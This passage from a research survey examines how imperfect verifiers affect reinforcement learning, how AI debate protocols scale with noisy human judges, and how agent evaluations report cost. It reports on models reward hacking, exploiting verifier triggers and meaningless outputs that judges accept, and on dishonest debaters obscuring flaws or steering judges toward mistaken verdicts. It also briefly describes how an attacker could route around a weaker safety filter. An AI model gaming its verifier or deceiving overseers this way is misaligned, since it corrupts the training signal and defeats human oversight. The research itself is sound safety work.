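| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases were almost equally correlated with wrong answers. The rarer one disappeared before the model could learn to rely on it, and the more common one became dominant. Phrases correlated with right answers become more common even if they start out rare, because correct training also reinforces them. They then lead to a plateau.

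The verifier also has to reward a trigger often enough for models to exploit it. When it rewarded the programming word only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error at all, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

These results are consistent with training favoring whichever kind of answer gets more reward on average. When the verifier rewards the trigger 50% of the time, a wrong answer with the trigger gets an average reward of 0.5, while an ordinary answer gets an average reward equal to the model's accuracy. Ordinary answers therefore get more reward once accuracy passes 50%, and clean training gets well past that point. When the verifier rewards the trigger 80% of the time, ordinary answers get more reward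 only once accuracy passes 80%, which is close to the best the model ever reaches. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage is calculated from true scores, so it is the same whether the verifier rewards the trigger every time or half the time.

A verifier error that ruins training for one model can be harmless for another. A Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions never wrote the programming word, so it trained as if the verifier were perfect. The near-miss error hurt it more than it hurt the other models. It could already produce nearly right answers, and its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%.

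A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, apparently because it rewarded them for guessing consistently too high or too low.

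### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

In the arithmetic task, the verifier rewarded the same habit on every problem. An error in an answer key rewards one wrong answer to one problem, so no single habit can exploit all such errors. These errors can still do lasting damage if the model already tends to give the wrong answers they reward.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and replaced some of the correct labels with wrong answers from the same model. With 10% of the labels wrong, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than after clean training. The gap grew with the share of wrong labels and reached 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. Training on only wrong labels worked no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required box.

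On a problem with such a label, the verifier rejects right answers and accepts a wrong one that the model often gives. Its J on that problem is negative, even if its average J over all problems is high. Repeating the problem doesn't cancel the error, because the label is the same each time. Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after three passes through the data, so the wrong labels seem to have lowered the model's final performance rather than just slowed its training. The model earned 149% more reward on wrong labels than on clean ones, so the reward didn't reveal the problem either.

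Using random numbers as labels did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The model's answers rarely match a random label, but when only one in a group of 16 does, it gets a very large advantage, which may explain some of the damage.

Zhu and Kang then tried five improved training algorithms with half the labels wrong. Some correct biases in the updates, some discard groups of answers with identical scores, and some change the clipping. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean labels. None beat ordinary GRPO on the same noisy labels by more than 2 points on every benchmark. One rescales the rewards using the verifier's error rates, and it failed even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates. Those rates are averages, so they don't identify which problems have the wrong labels.

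These results seem to contradict Plesner and colleagues, who call an imperfect verifier "good enough" for training. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the type of error. Plesner and colleagues studied random errors that cancel over many rounds, and they say their experiments don't model persistent blind spots. At 10% noise, the two studies nearly agree. One found a loss of less than a point for errors shared by a whole group, and the other found a loss of 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang argue that earlier claims of robustness are invalid because many supposedly wrong labels were right. This criticism applies to an earlier study of wrong labels, but not to experiments that reversed the scores of a correct verifier.

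Plesner and colleagues also tried replacing the unit tests with a language model that judged whether code would pass, and the smaller of the two judges they tried was clearly not good enough. With this 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 70.4% after 39 steps and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached with real tests. They did only one training run per judge, and the judges scored different problems from those used to measure the true score, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model exploited the smaller judge.

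Persistent errors don't always do damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a public set of Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang trained a small Qwen model for 400 steps with the original tests, and again with a replacement set of about 105 tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two trained models' scores on new problems differed by only 0.20 points, and the difference is unlikely to exceed 0.75.

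The share of rewarded errors in Zhang's experiment was the same at the end of training as in the first steps. The incorrect programs were real attempts to solve the problems but had bugs, and a bug that the tests for one problem miss won't necessarily help on another. About half of the apparent errors were real bugs, and the rest came from flaws in the larger set of tests. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show what a more capable model would find.

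### Why an error rate measured before training can mislead

A developer usually tests a verifier on a fixed collection of answers. The resulting error rate is an average over the kinds of answers in that collection, but training changes which kinds the model writes. Suppose that 1% of an untrained model's wrong answers contain a trigger and that the verifier makes no other errors. Its measured J is 0.99. If training spreads the trigger to every answer, the same verifier accepts all wrong answers and its J falls to 0.

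Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar reversal with real verifiers for mathematics. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognise right answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed test set, this raised the share it recognised from 49% to 62% and made its approvals more reliable. But when they used this verifier to train another model, the reward surged after about 450 steps while the true score, as judged by GPT-4o, dropped steeply. The model being trained had learned to produce certain meaningless outputs that the verifier accepted. Its best version averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the less accurate verifier that had not been fine-tuned.

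The verifier without fine-tuning also accepted many meaningless answers when Huang and colleagues tested it directly. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to find these answers. A verifier that gives only a verdict, without first writing out its reasoning, accepted almost none of them. When they used it in training, its scores stayed within 0.4 points of GPT-4o's.

Wrong rejections can also increase as the model improves. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers have more complicated forms. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that verifiers catch fewer errors by strong models, but their figures come from fixed sets of answers, so they treat the change during training as a hypothesis for verifiers that use an answer key.

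The developer can track false approvals by having a trusted checker examine a few accepted answers during training. In a run like those of Egashira and colleagues, 20 checks every 10 steps would total 1,000, less than 1% of the answers. At two minutes per check, people would need 33 hours. A sample of 20 is too small to detect a rise in false approvals from 1% to 3%, but it would show if most approvals had become wrong. The developer could then stop training and return to an earlier version of the model.

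### What it costs to repair a verifier

Preventing the damage takes many more trusted checks than detecting it. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with the perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier on every tenth step, models that would have plateaued were only delayed, and they approached the accuracy of clean training. The same schedule slowed the collapse caused by the programming word but didn't prevent it, which required the perfect verifier on every second step.

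In a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each, checking all the answers at every tenth step would take 12,800 trusted checks, and checking them at every second step would take 64,000. At two minutes per check, people would need about 430 hours for the first schedule and 2,130 for the second.

The need for such frequent checks is consistent with the results on how often a trigger is rewarded. With a perfect verifier on every second step, the trigger works half the time, and with one on every tenth step it still works 90% of the time. In most of these runs the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned almost nothing from the steps that relied on it. A run with only the 50 trusted steps would show whether the other 450 improved the models enough to justify their compute.

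Improving a verifier takes less compute if its main error is rejecting correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck rejected answers. Rechecking added 6% to the time per training step and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another.

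Most of this gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain was about 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The other three benchmarks might understate the improvement because they used the same rule-based checker for grading, which may again have rejected right answers. The 6% also leaves out the one-time work of building the second checker, including collecting 638,000 labelled examples. A version of that checker that reasoned before giving a verdict gave similar accuracy but lengthened training from 18.7 to 53.7 hours.

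Huang and colleagues got a similar gain with a larger overhead. Their combination of a rule-based checker and a language model took 25.7% more training time and raised accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%. Training the rule-based run for longer didn't close the gap. If a checker rejects every right answer to a problem, for example because of formatting, the model can't learn from that problem however often it tries.

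Both repairs let the verifier accept more answers, but neither removes wrong approvals. The added language model can also introduce new ones, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier did. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which hardening judges against known triggers prevented all eight collapses seen before, but a new search found other triggers that fooled the hardened judges up to 31% of the time.

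Correcting labels gave larger gains. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a public dataset for turning questions into database queries. One team member proposed corrections and a second person checked them, which changed 372 of the examples. Training on the corrected set gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points higher for five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. If each person spent ten minutes per example, the work took 200 hours. The corrected labels could be reused for all five models, but spot checks of a trained model's answers must be repeated for every run.

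An audit can help a developer decide which tests to repair first, but it doesn't show how much a repair will help. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each of 250 training problems, or 4,000 in total, and recorded which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The results predicted which problems would reward wrong code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those rewards. But replacing all the tests had improved accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have gained almost nothing from the repairs.

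### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of damage an error does depends on its structure, and the amount depends on its rate. The arithmetic experiments strongly support this. Qwen's score fell by about 3 points with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but by 85 with one that accepted wrong answers only if they contained a certain word.

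However, the rate and structure of errors are harder to separate than the conclusion suggests. The programming word ruined the models when it was always rewarded but had almost no effect when it was rewarded half the time, which is a difference in rate. The conclusion is also partly circular. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and a developer may learn this only by training the model. A developer who already knows the trigger can use its frequency and conditional advantage to predict before training whether the error is exploitable, but the evidence for this method comes from one arithmetic task.

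Nearly all the training studies in the survey use Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which six models were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat heavily during later training. The survey may therefore overstate how readily other models exploit a verifier. It could also understate the danger from the most capable systems, because the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and a weak model may miss a trigger that a stronger one would find.

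Chance also affects whether a run collapses. In another study in the survey, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs against the same judge collapsed. A developer who trained once and saw no collapse could easily have been lucky, and repeating the run ten times to find out would take ten times the compute. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction and type of effects across studies, because the models, budgets and standards of correctness differ too much to compare the sizes of the effects. Their conclusion is a good reason to look for triggers before trusting a low error rate, but a developer can't use it to work out how many trusted checks a particular verifier needs.

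## AI debate with uncertain human judges

Trusted people are too slow to check every answer a model writes in training, and some work is too long or technical for one person to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models with only a few human judgments. One AI system defends an answer, another looks for a flaw in it, and they narrow their dispute to a single step that a person can judge without following the rest.

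*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system has written a large change to a program, and a second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes a call to a software library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A person can check that quickly without understanding the code.

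One human judgment may not be enough if people disagree about the disputed step, or if any one of many disputed steps could overturn the answer. Most of what researchers know about the extra compute and interaction needed comes from theorems about idealised debates. The experiments use code, logic, mathematics and image tasks, not safety tasks.

### Human judgment as an oracle

The theory treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, called queries. When the rules of the debate call for a query, the developer has to ask a real person. The debaters can also query the oracle, but they do this by predicting what a person would say, which takes compute but no human time.

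The human effort in a debate is therefore measured by the number of queries made on the judge's side. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), people are needed only during training. Afterwards the operator still runs the debate but trusts the first system's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

### Debates without noise

If everyone gives the same answer to the same question, one human judgment can settle a very long argument. The 2023 protocol does it like this, with Alice as the defender and Bob as the critic:

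1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier results it uses. If the step is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong too, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. The judge does no more work for a hundred million steps than for a hundred, but the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The protocol relies on cross-examination, which lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript and lets all parties question separate copies of a debater, which can't coordinate their answers.

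*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read instead of the questions people answer. It represents the problem as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(s) bits for a circuit of *s* gates, then three more bits for the values of that gate and its two inputs. The total is log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 33 for a billion gates.

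They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. For a million bits, that minimum is about 20. Their protocol needs 43 with a million input bits and a trillion gates, so the paper is too generous when it gives 20 as the approximate number of queries regardless of how complex the problem is. Still, 43 is tiny, and it is consistent with the constant count of 2023 because nearly all of these bits only specify where to look. Both results assume a judge who makes no errors.

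### When judges vary at random

People often disagree about questions such as whether a study has a serious flaw. The 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* models this disagreement by putting each query to a randomly chosen person. The answer is then "yes" with some probability, which the debate has to establish.

The required precision depends on a number K, defined so that if no question's probability of a "yes" changes by more than ε, the probability that the whole argument ends in "yes" changes by less than Kε. An average over many people's answers has a K of about 1. If the result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, K can be as large as the number of answers, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

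In the protocol for uncertain human judges, Alice states at each step how likely a person is to say "yes". The debaters then jointly draw a random number that decides the answer, so neither can choose it. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. For example, Alice leaves a study out of a review of caffeine and learning, and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob disputes this, the developer asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

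The published proof sets d = 150K, rounded up, and asks for

r = 192 · d² · ln 100

human judgments per dispute. For K = 1, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. For K = 2, it is 79.6 million. At two minutes each, the smaller number would take 663,000 hours.

The number is so large because the proof allows very little error. At K = 1, the raters' measured share must be within 1/600 of Alice's claim, so a claim of 75% fails if the measured share is 74.8%. A tolerance of five percentage points would need only about 920 judgments, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

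These are constants that make a proof work, not forecasts of what a real debate would need, and nobody has tried to make them small. Replacing the paper's bound on sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, the bound used for majority votes, is alone enough to cut the number sixfold to 3.3 million. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a computer-checked version of the proof. It uses different constants, which the conference paper advises readers to trust if in doubt. The growth with K² is more informative than the factor in front of it. Each probability has to be K times as precise, which takes K² times as many samples under the same inverse-square rule as in majority voting.

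People could also work through the whole argument themselves, at one judgment per step. With the printed constants and K = 1, a disputed debate takes less human work than this only if the argument has more than 20 million steps. In a debate, people make judgments only when Bob disputes a step, so the average amount of human work depends on how often he does, just as it depends on the escalation rate in a staged check.

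A single debate is also far from conclusive, because the protocol guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. At a 60% win rate, an exact calculation puts the number of debates a developer would need at about 130 for the majority result to be right 99% of the time. If Bob disputed a step in every one of them, people would have to give 2.6 billion judgments.

The debaters can need even more compute. To be sure of its probabilities, an honest debater in the proof samples about 50 million predicted judgments per step, or 50 billion for a 1,000-step argument. A model that could state an accurate probability directly would avoid most of this sampling.

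### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In the 2023 protocol, Alice has to write out her full argument, down to points that a person could judge. Recursive debate avoids this by having Alice break her claim into *q* sub-claims. The debaters pick one, and she breaks that one down again. After *d* levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. The complete tree has q^d sub-claims at the bottom, but each debate follows only one path through it.

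A dishonest Alice can exploit this by choosing sub-claims that nobody can check. Suppose she says that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of the ranges contains a factor. But to find which one, he would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared without prompting in earlier experiments.

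In prover-estimator debate, which appeared in June 2025, Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick one sub-claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. Her reward grows with the size of his error, but she loses reward if she gets the direction wrong. If one of *q* sub-claims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where he is off by only 1/*q*, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

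When Alice is honest, Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by being slightly too doubtful about many sub-claims at once. She is therefore guaranteed to be able to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable at a given level if errors with a probability of at most ε in each sub-claim can make the conclusion wrong with a probability of at most ρε. Over *d* levels, errors at the bottom can grow by a factor of up to ρ^d, which plays the same role as K in the 2023 protocol. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects correct answers along with false ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

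Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates, each ending with one human judgment, before it gets a useful signal. Without their method, picking sub-claims at random would take q^d debates. Their bound on Bob's computation grows faster than the number of debates, in proportion to ρ^(2(d+1)). With five levels, raising ρ from 4 to 6 multiplies the bound by about 130. Each additional sub-claim per level multiplies it by roughly eight, so the method suits arguments with only a few sub-claims at a time. The developer also has to update Bob several times for every update to Alice, because the guarantee assumes he has adapted to her current strategy.

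The July 2026 revision repairs the theorem by correcting an error in how the 2025 version defined stability. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* criticises another part of the 2025 version, a construction that made arguments stable by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence. A debater could supply pieces of evidence that look independent in every check a judge could run but have errors in common, and the vote would lose its safety margin. The revision drops that construction, and its definition of stability allows for correlated errors.

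### Letting the critic reject fragile arguments

The October 2026 protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors. At each level:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answers have to imply the claim under a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote.
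2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that one.

After *d* levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and Alice loses if her answer to it was wrong. The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is mathematically the same as the stability in prover-estimator debate. To calculate ρ, Bob finds the smallest total weight he can spread across the sub-claims so that any set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. He then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, so if the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim.

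For a majority vote, ρ follows from a short calculation. Suppose Alice says that a share *f* of the published papers on a question support her claim. If the claim is false, at most half of them really do, so she must be wrong about at least f − ½ of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the share *f* that she counts as support, so he finds a false one with a probability of at least (f − ½)/f. Therefore

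ρ = f / (f − ½).

This holds when there are many sub-claims, but rounding matters when there are few. For example, if Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, the exact value is 50, while the formula gives 100. Bob would then have to check all 50 papers, because a single false claim of support would overturn the majority.

Noise in the evidence makes such majorities narrower. If two thirds of the papers support a claim but a random 20% of the verdicts on them are reversed, the share that appears to support it falls to 60%. With 35% reversed, it falls to 55%. If this happens at each of five levels, the cost grows as follows:

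| Verdicts reversed | Apparent support | ρ | ρ⁵ | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie | Judging time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 4 | 1,024 | about 4,700 | 157 hours |
| 20% | 60% | 6 | 7,776 | about 35,800 | 1,190 hours |
| 35% | 55% | 11 | 161,051 | about 742,000 | 24,700 hours |

Bob catches a lie in one debate with probability at least ρ^(−d), so a 99% chance of catching it takes about 4.6 times ρ^d debates. Every row has the same chance of catching a lie, but the last row requires 157 times as much debate as the first. That is still far less than an exhaustive search would take, because when each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the full tree has 9.5 billion sub-claims at the bottom.

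The depth of the argument affects the amount of work as much as the noise does. At ρ = 11, three levels take 1,331 units of work, close to what five levels take at ρ = 4. A developer whose evidence is noisy can therefore greatly reduce the work by finding shallower arguments, provided that people can still judge the larger sub-claims at the bottom.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee holds on average over many questions, the new protocol gives a guarantee for every question. It also makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

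### Whether people or debaters do the extra work

Taken literally, the October protocol ends every run with a human judgment, so people would make every judgment in the last column of the table. But Li and colleagues describe the growth as inference-time computation, and the debaters could do most of it. If Bob can predict human judgments, as the 2023 theory assumes, he can rehearse all 4,700 debates against Alice and bring people only one sub-claim on which he expects them to rule against her. An honest Alice would win that check whichever sub-claim he chose. People would then make one judgment, and the rest of the work would be forward passes.

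This works less well if Bob's predictions are noisy. If they are wrong 1% of the time, then in the first row of the table he would report about 47 false alarms along with the four or five real lies he could expect to find. People would have to check around 50 sub-claims instead of one, which would take about 100 minutes, still far less than 157 hours.

Noise in the human verdicts matters more, because the protocol assumes there is none. If people judge all 4,700 debates and err at random 1% of the time, an honest Alice loses about 47 of them, although one loss is supposed to prove that she lied. The developer can fix this by having six more people judge each debate she loses and taking the majority of the seven verdicts, which adds about 300 judgments. But if each judge is right only 60% of the time, she loses a large share of the debates and each loss needs hundreds more votes to settle,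 so the total would be on the order of a million judgments.

The count also leaves out any human work needed to check Alice's breakdowns. The theory assumes that a simple rule, which people can easily verify, decides whether a set of sub-claims settles the claim above it. But in a literature survey, somebody may have to confirm that the 99 papers are the relevant ones. If a person had to do this at every level, a debate with five levels would need six human judgments instead of one.

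### Why better rules alone can't avoid the growth

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if human judgment is a black box. If every level of a d-level argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker that errs with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries. For ρ = 4, five levels and a 1% error rate, the minimum is 1,004 queries, while 4,700 debates are enough. The two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

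The proof treats Bob and the judge as one checker and gives it the complete tree of sub-claims. Many different sets of answers at the bottom of the tree could each reverse the conclusion if they changed. With *m* queries, the checker can't look at all of these sets often, so there is at least one that it looks at with probability at most m/ρ^d. If the answers in only that set were different, the conclusion would be false, and the checker would almost never notice.

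The bound applies to the combined total of Bob's predictions and the judge's questions, so it doesn't imply that people must do the work. It is therefore compatible with the 2023 protocol, where Bob checks the entire argument himself and a human makes a single judgment.

To escape the bound, a protocol would have to use something about human judgment beyond its answers. In classical complexity theory, similar limits disappear once a protocol can use the code of the program that does the judging. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for people, because it would essentially require reading the code behind a human judgment. A weaker assumption might be enough, such as that answers to related questions follow a simple algebraic pattern. Other researchers have used this assumption to build protocols without debate, but nobody has shown that human judgments have such a pattern. Li and colleagues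 also ask whether a protocol could use the limits on Alice's computing power.

### Experiments with model judges

Experiments could show whether real debates come close to these numbers, but most have used language models as both debaters and judges. Such studies can measure how often a judge errs, but not how long a person takes to reach a verdict or how much people disagree. The two minutes per judgment assumed above is a guess, and every figure in hours changes in proportion to it.

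Debate doesn't help every judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested it on code and logic problems and found that it improved on simpler methods when the judge's ability was above a threshold. The pairs above this threshold included Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. These judges are only slightly weaker than the debaters, a much smaller gap than the one between people and AI systems far more capable than them. A threshold would make sense if debate, like majority voting, can only improve a judgment that is already better than chance.

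A debater can also learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* studies this without training any model, by generating several candidate answers or arguments and keeping the one that does best with the judge. With ten candidates, accuracy rose by 20% to 40% on programming, puzzle and formal mathematics tasks, but in some cases selection began to favour candidates that fooled the judge. Debates with more rounds were less prone to this. Ten candidates take about ten times as many tokens as one, and a rebuttal adds another round of text for the judge to read.

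Some of the benefit may not come from debate itself. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer unopposed. With a fixed judge model, the judge's accuracy fell under consultancy as the arguing system became more capable, but stayed level under debate. However, debate barely did better than running the same judge several times on randomly chosen parts of the image and combining the verdicts. When the judges were trained for the task, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

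That comparison is useful for allocating compute, because if repeated runs of the judge work almost as well as debate, an operator could use the debaters' compute for more runs instead. It is weaker evidence about the protocols described above, because image classification involves no long chain of reasoning for a critic to narrow down.

### Judges who are consistently wrong

All these protocols take the oracle's answers as the standard of truth. If most people would wrongly approve a step, that step is correct within the theory, and Alice is right to rely on it. The 2023 protocol can handle random variation in people's judgments because it measures that variation, but it measures a shared mistake just as accurately and so accepts it as correct.

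The debaters also have a reason to look for such mistakes. A dishonest Alice can arrange her argument so that the false sub-claims are ones people tend to accept. Bob may then pick a false sub-claim in every debate and still lose. Limits on sensitivity don't prevent this, because they only affect how likely Bob is to reach a false sub-claim, not how people judge it. In training, a verifier with systematic errors creates the same problem.

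A dishonest Bob can exploit the same weakness against an honest Alice. In a tree with 9.5 billion sub-claims at the bottom, an error rate of one in a million leaves about 9,500 on which people would wrongly rule against her. Bob needs to find only one and steer the debate toward it. The majority votes higher up could easily correct for a single wrong verdict, but each debate follows one path to one sub-claim, so those votes are never taken.

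The developer could make the random choices instead of Bob, which would make such sub-claims hard to reach on purpose. A few losses would then no longer prove that Alice had lied, and the developer would have to estimate how often people are wrong to tell honest losses from dishonest ones. That estimate requires questions whose answers are known from another source, and such questions are scarce for the kind of work that debate is meant to check.

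In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong on a limited set of questions, or on a set chosen at random. A later paper on prover-estimator debate, revised in 2026, still lists systematic human error for future work, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in the sub-claims they choose.

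## What evaluations report about cost, and what they leave out

The theorems about debate give the number of judgments a method needs as its evidence gets noisier, but experiments rarely measure anything comparable. Some evaluations report how much compute or interaction a system uses on ordinary tasks, and others report how noise changes its results, but very few report how noise changes the amount of compute or interaction it uses.

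### Leaderboards that publish cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations of AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, must control for cost. The paper ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and reported the mean total cost in dollars alongside the mean accuracy.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did this on a much larger scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and published accuracy, dollar cost and token use. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total. On one web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost about nine times as much as another ($1,577 against $171), while their accuracy differed by 2 percentage points. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper model was at least as accurate as the most expensive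 one.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which ranked 101 agents on command-line tasks, lacks this level of detail on what each run cost.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, plots scores against cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning competition score as 24% at $0.20 per task. But two of the foundation's rules would hide a steep rise in spending or in the number of actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it would omit a system whose cost rose above that limit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a cap on actions at five times the human median for each level. If noise made an agent need six times the median, the agent would fail the level, and its need for more actions would look like lower ability.

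Noise can also affect a reported cost when nobody adds it on purpose. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) presents a puzzle solver that scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task in the official test and 76.1% at $19.69 in its developers' own test. The paper attributes the higher cost to repeating failed calls to the model's servers. This explanation is a guess. The two tests used different puzzles, and 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 had already failed in the cheaper test, so failures could explain the gap only if they were even more frequent or more expensive in the official one. The paper treats the lower figure as the system's real requirement, but an operator with unreliable servers would pay closer to the higher one.

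Interpolating between systems, as on these leaderboards, doesn't carry over to safety. Kapoor and colleagues draw straight lines between the best agents on their charts because an operator can get an intermediate cost and accuracy by sending a random 30% of tasks to one agent and 70% to another. If an operator split traffic between two safety filters this way, an attacker could resend a request until it reached the weaker filter. If that filter received 70% of requests, three tries would be enough 97% of the time.

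### Noise without cost figures

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's costs vary between runs and how noise affects its accuracy, but not how noise affects its costs. They tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and airline customer service. To measure how steady costs were, they ran every task five times, divided the standard deviation of each cost by its mean, and turned the average ratio into a score between 0 and 1. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and divided the accuracy under each disturbance by the accuracy without it.

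Neither score reflects a rise in cost. An agent that repeats each failed call until it works keeps its accuracy and gets a perfect robustness score, although it makes 25% more calls on average. Most of the models scored near the maximum for tool failures and changed formats, so their costs might have distinguished them better than their accuracy did. If an agent uses fifty times as many tokens in every run, the mean and standard deviation of its token use both grow fiftyfold, so its steadiness score stays the same. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the spread of coding agents' costs grew almost in proportion to their mean.

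Wang and colleagues, who added noise to agents' users and tools, came closer to reporting the added cost. They define robustness as the relative change in any of their measures between clean and noisy conditions. Applied to average tokens, this would give the growth in token use at one noise level, but their tables, including those in the appendix, give only success rates.

The next table sets these studies beside several from earlier sections.

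| Study | What it tests | Cost figures | Cost under noise or shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | AI agents | Dollars and tokens | Not measured |
| Rabanser and colleagues | AI agents | Spread over repeated runs | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | AI agents | Defined but not in the tables | Not in the tables |
| Leong | Safety classifiers | None for the extra review | Not measured |
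| Zargarbashi and colleagues | Image certificates | Forward passes | Only implied by approval rates |
| Majhi and colleagues | Jailbreak filter | Price per million prompts | Escalation rates for new and disguised attacks |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reasoning models | Reasoning tokens | Reasoning tokens under attack |

The last two rows show that such measurements are possible, and one of them concerns a safety filter. However, neither study held quality fixed while varying the noise. READY sets a quality target and reports how much human review each agent needs to meet it, but only on one set of medical audits with no added noise.

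### A reporting protocol with one line missing

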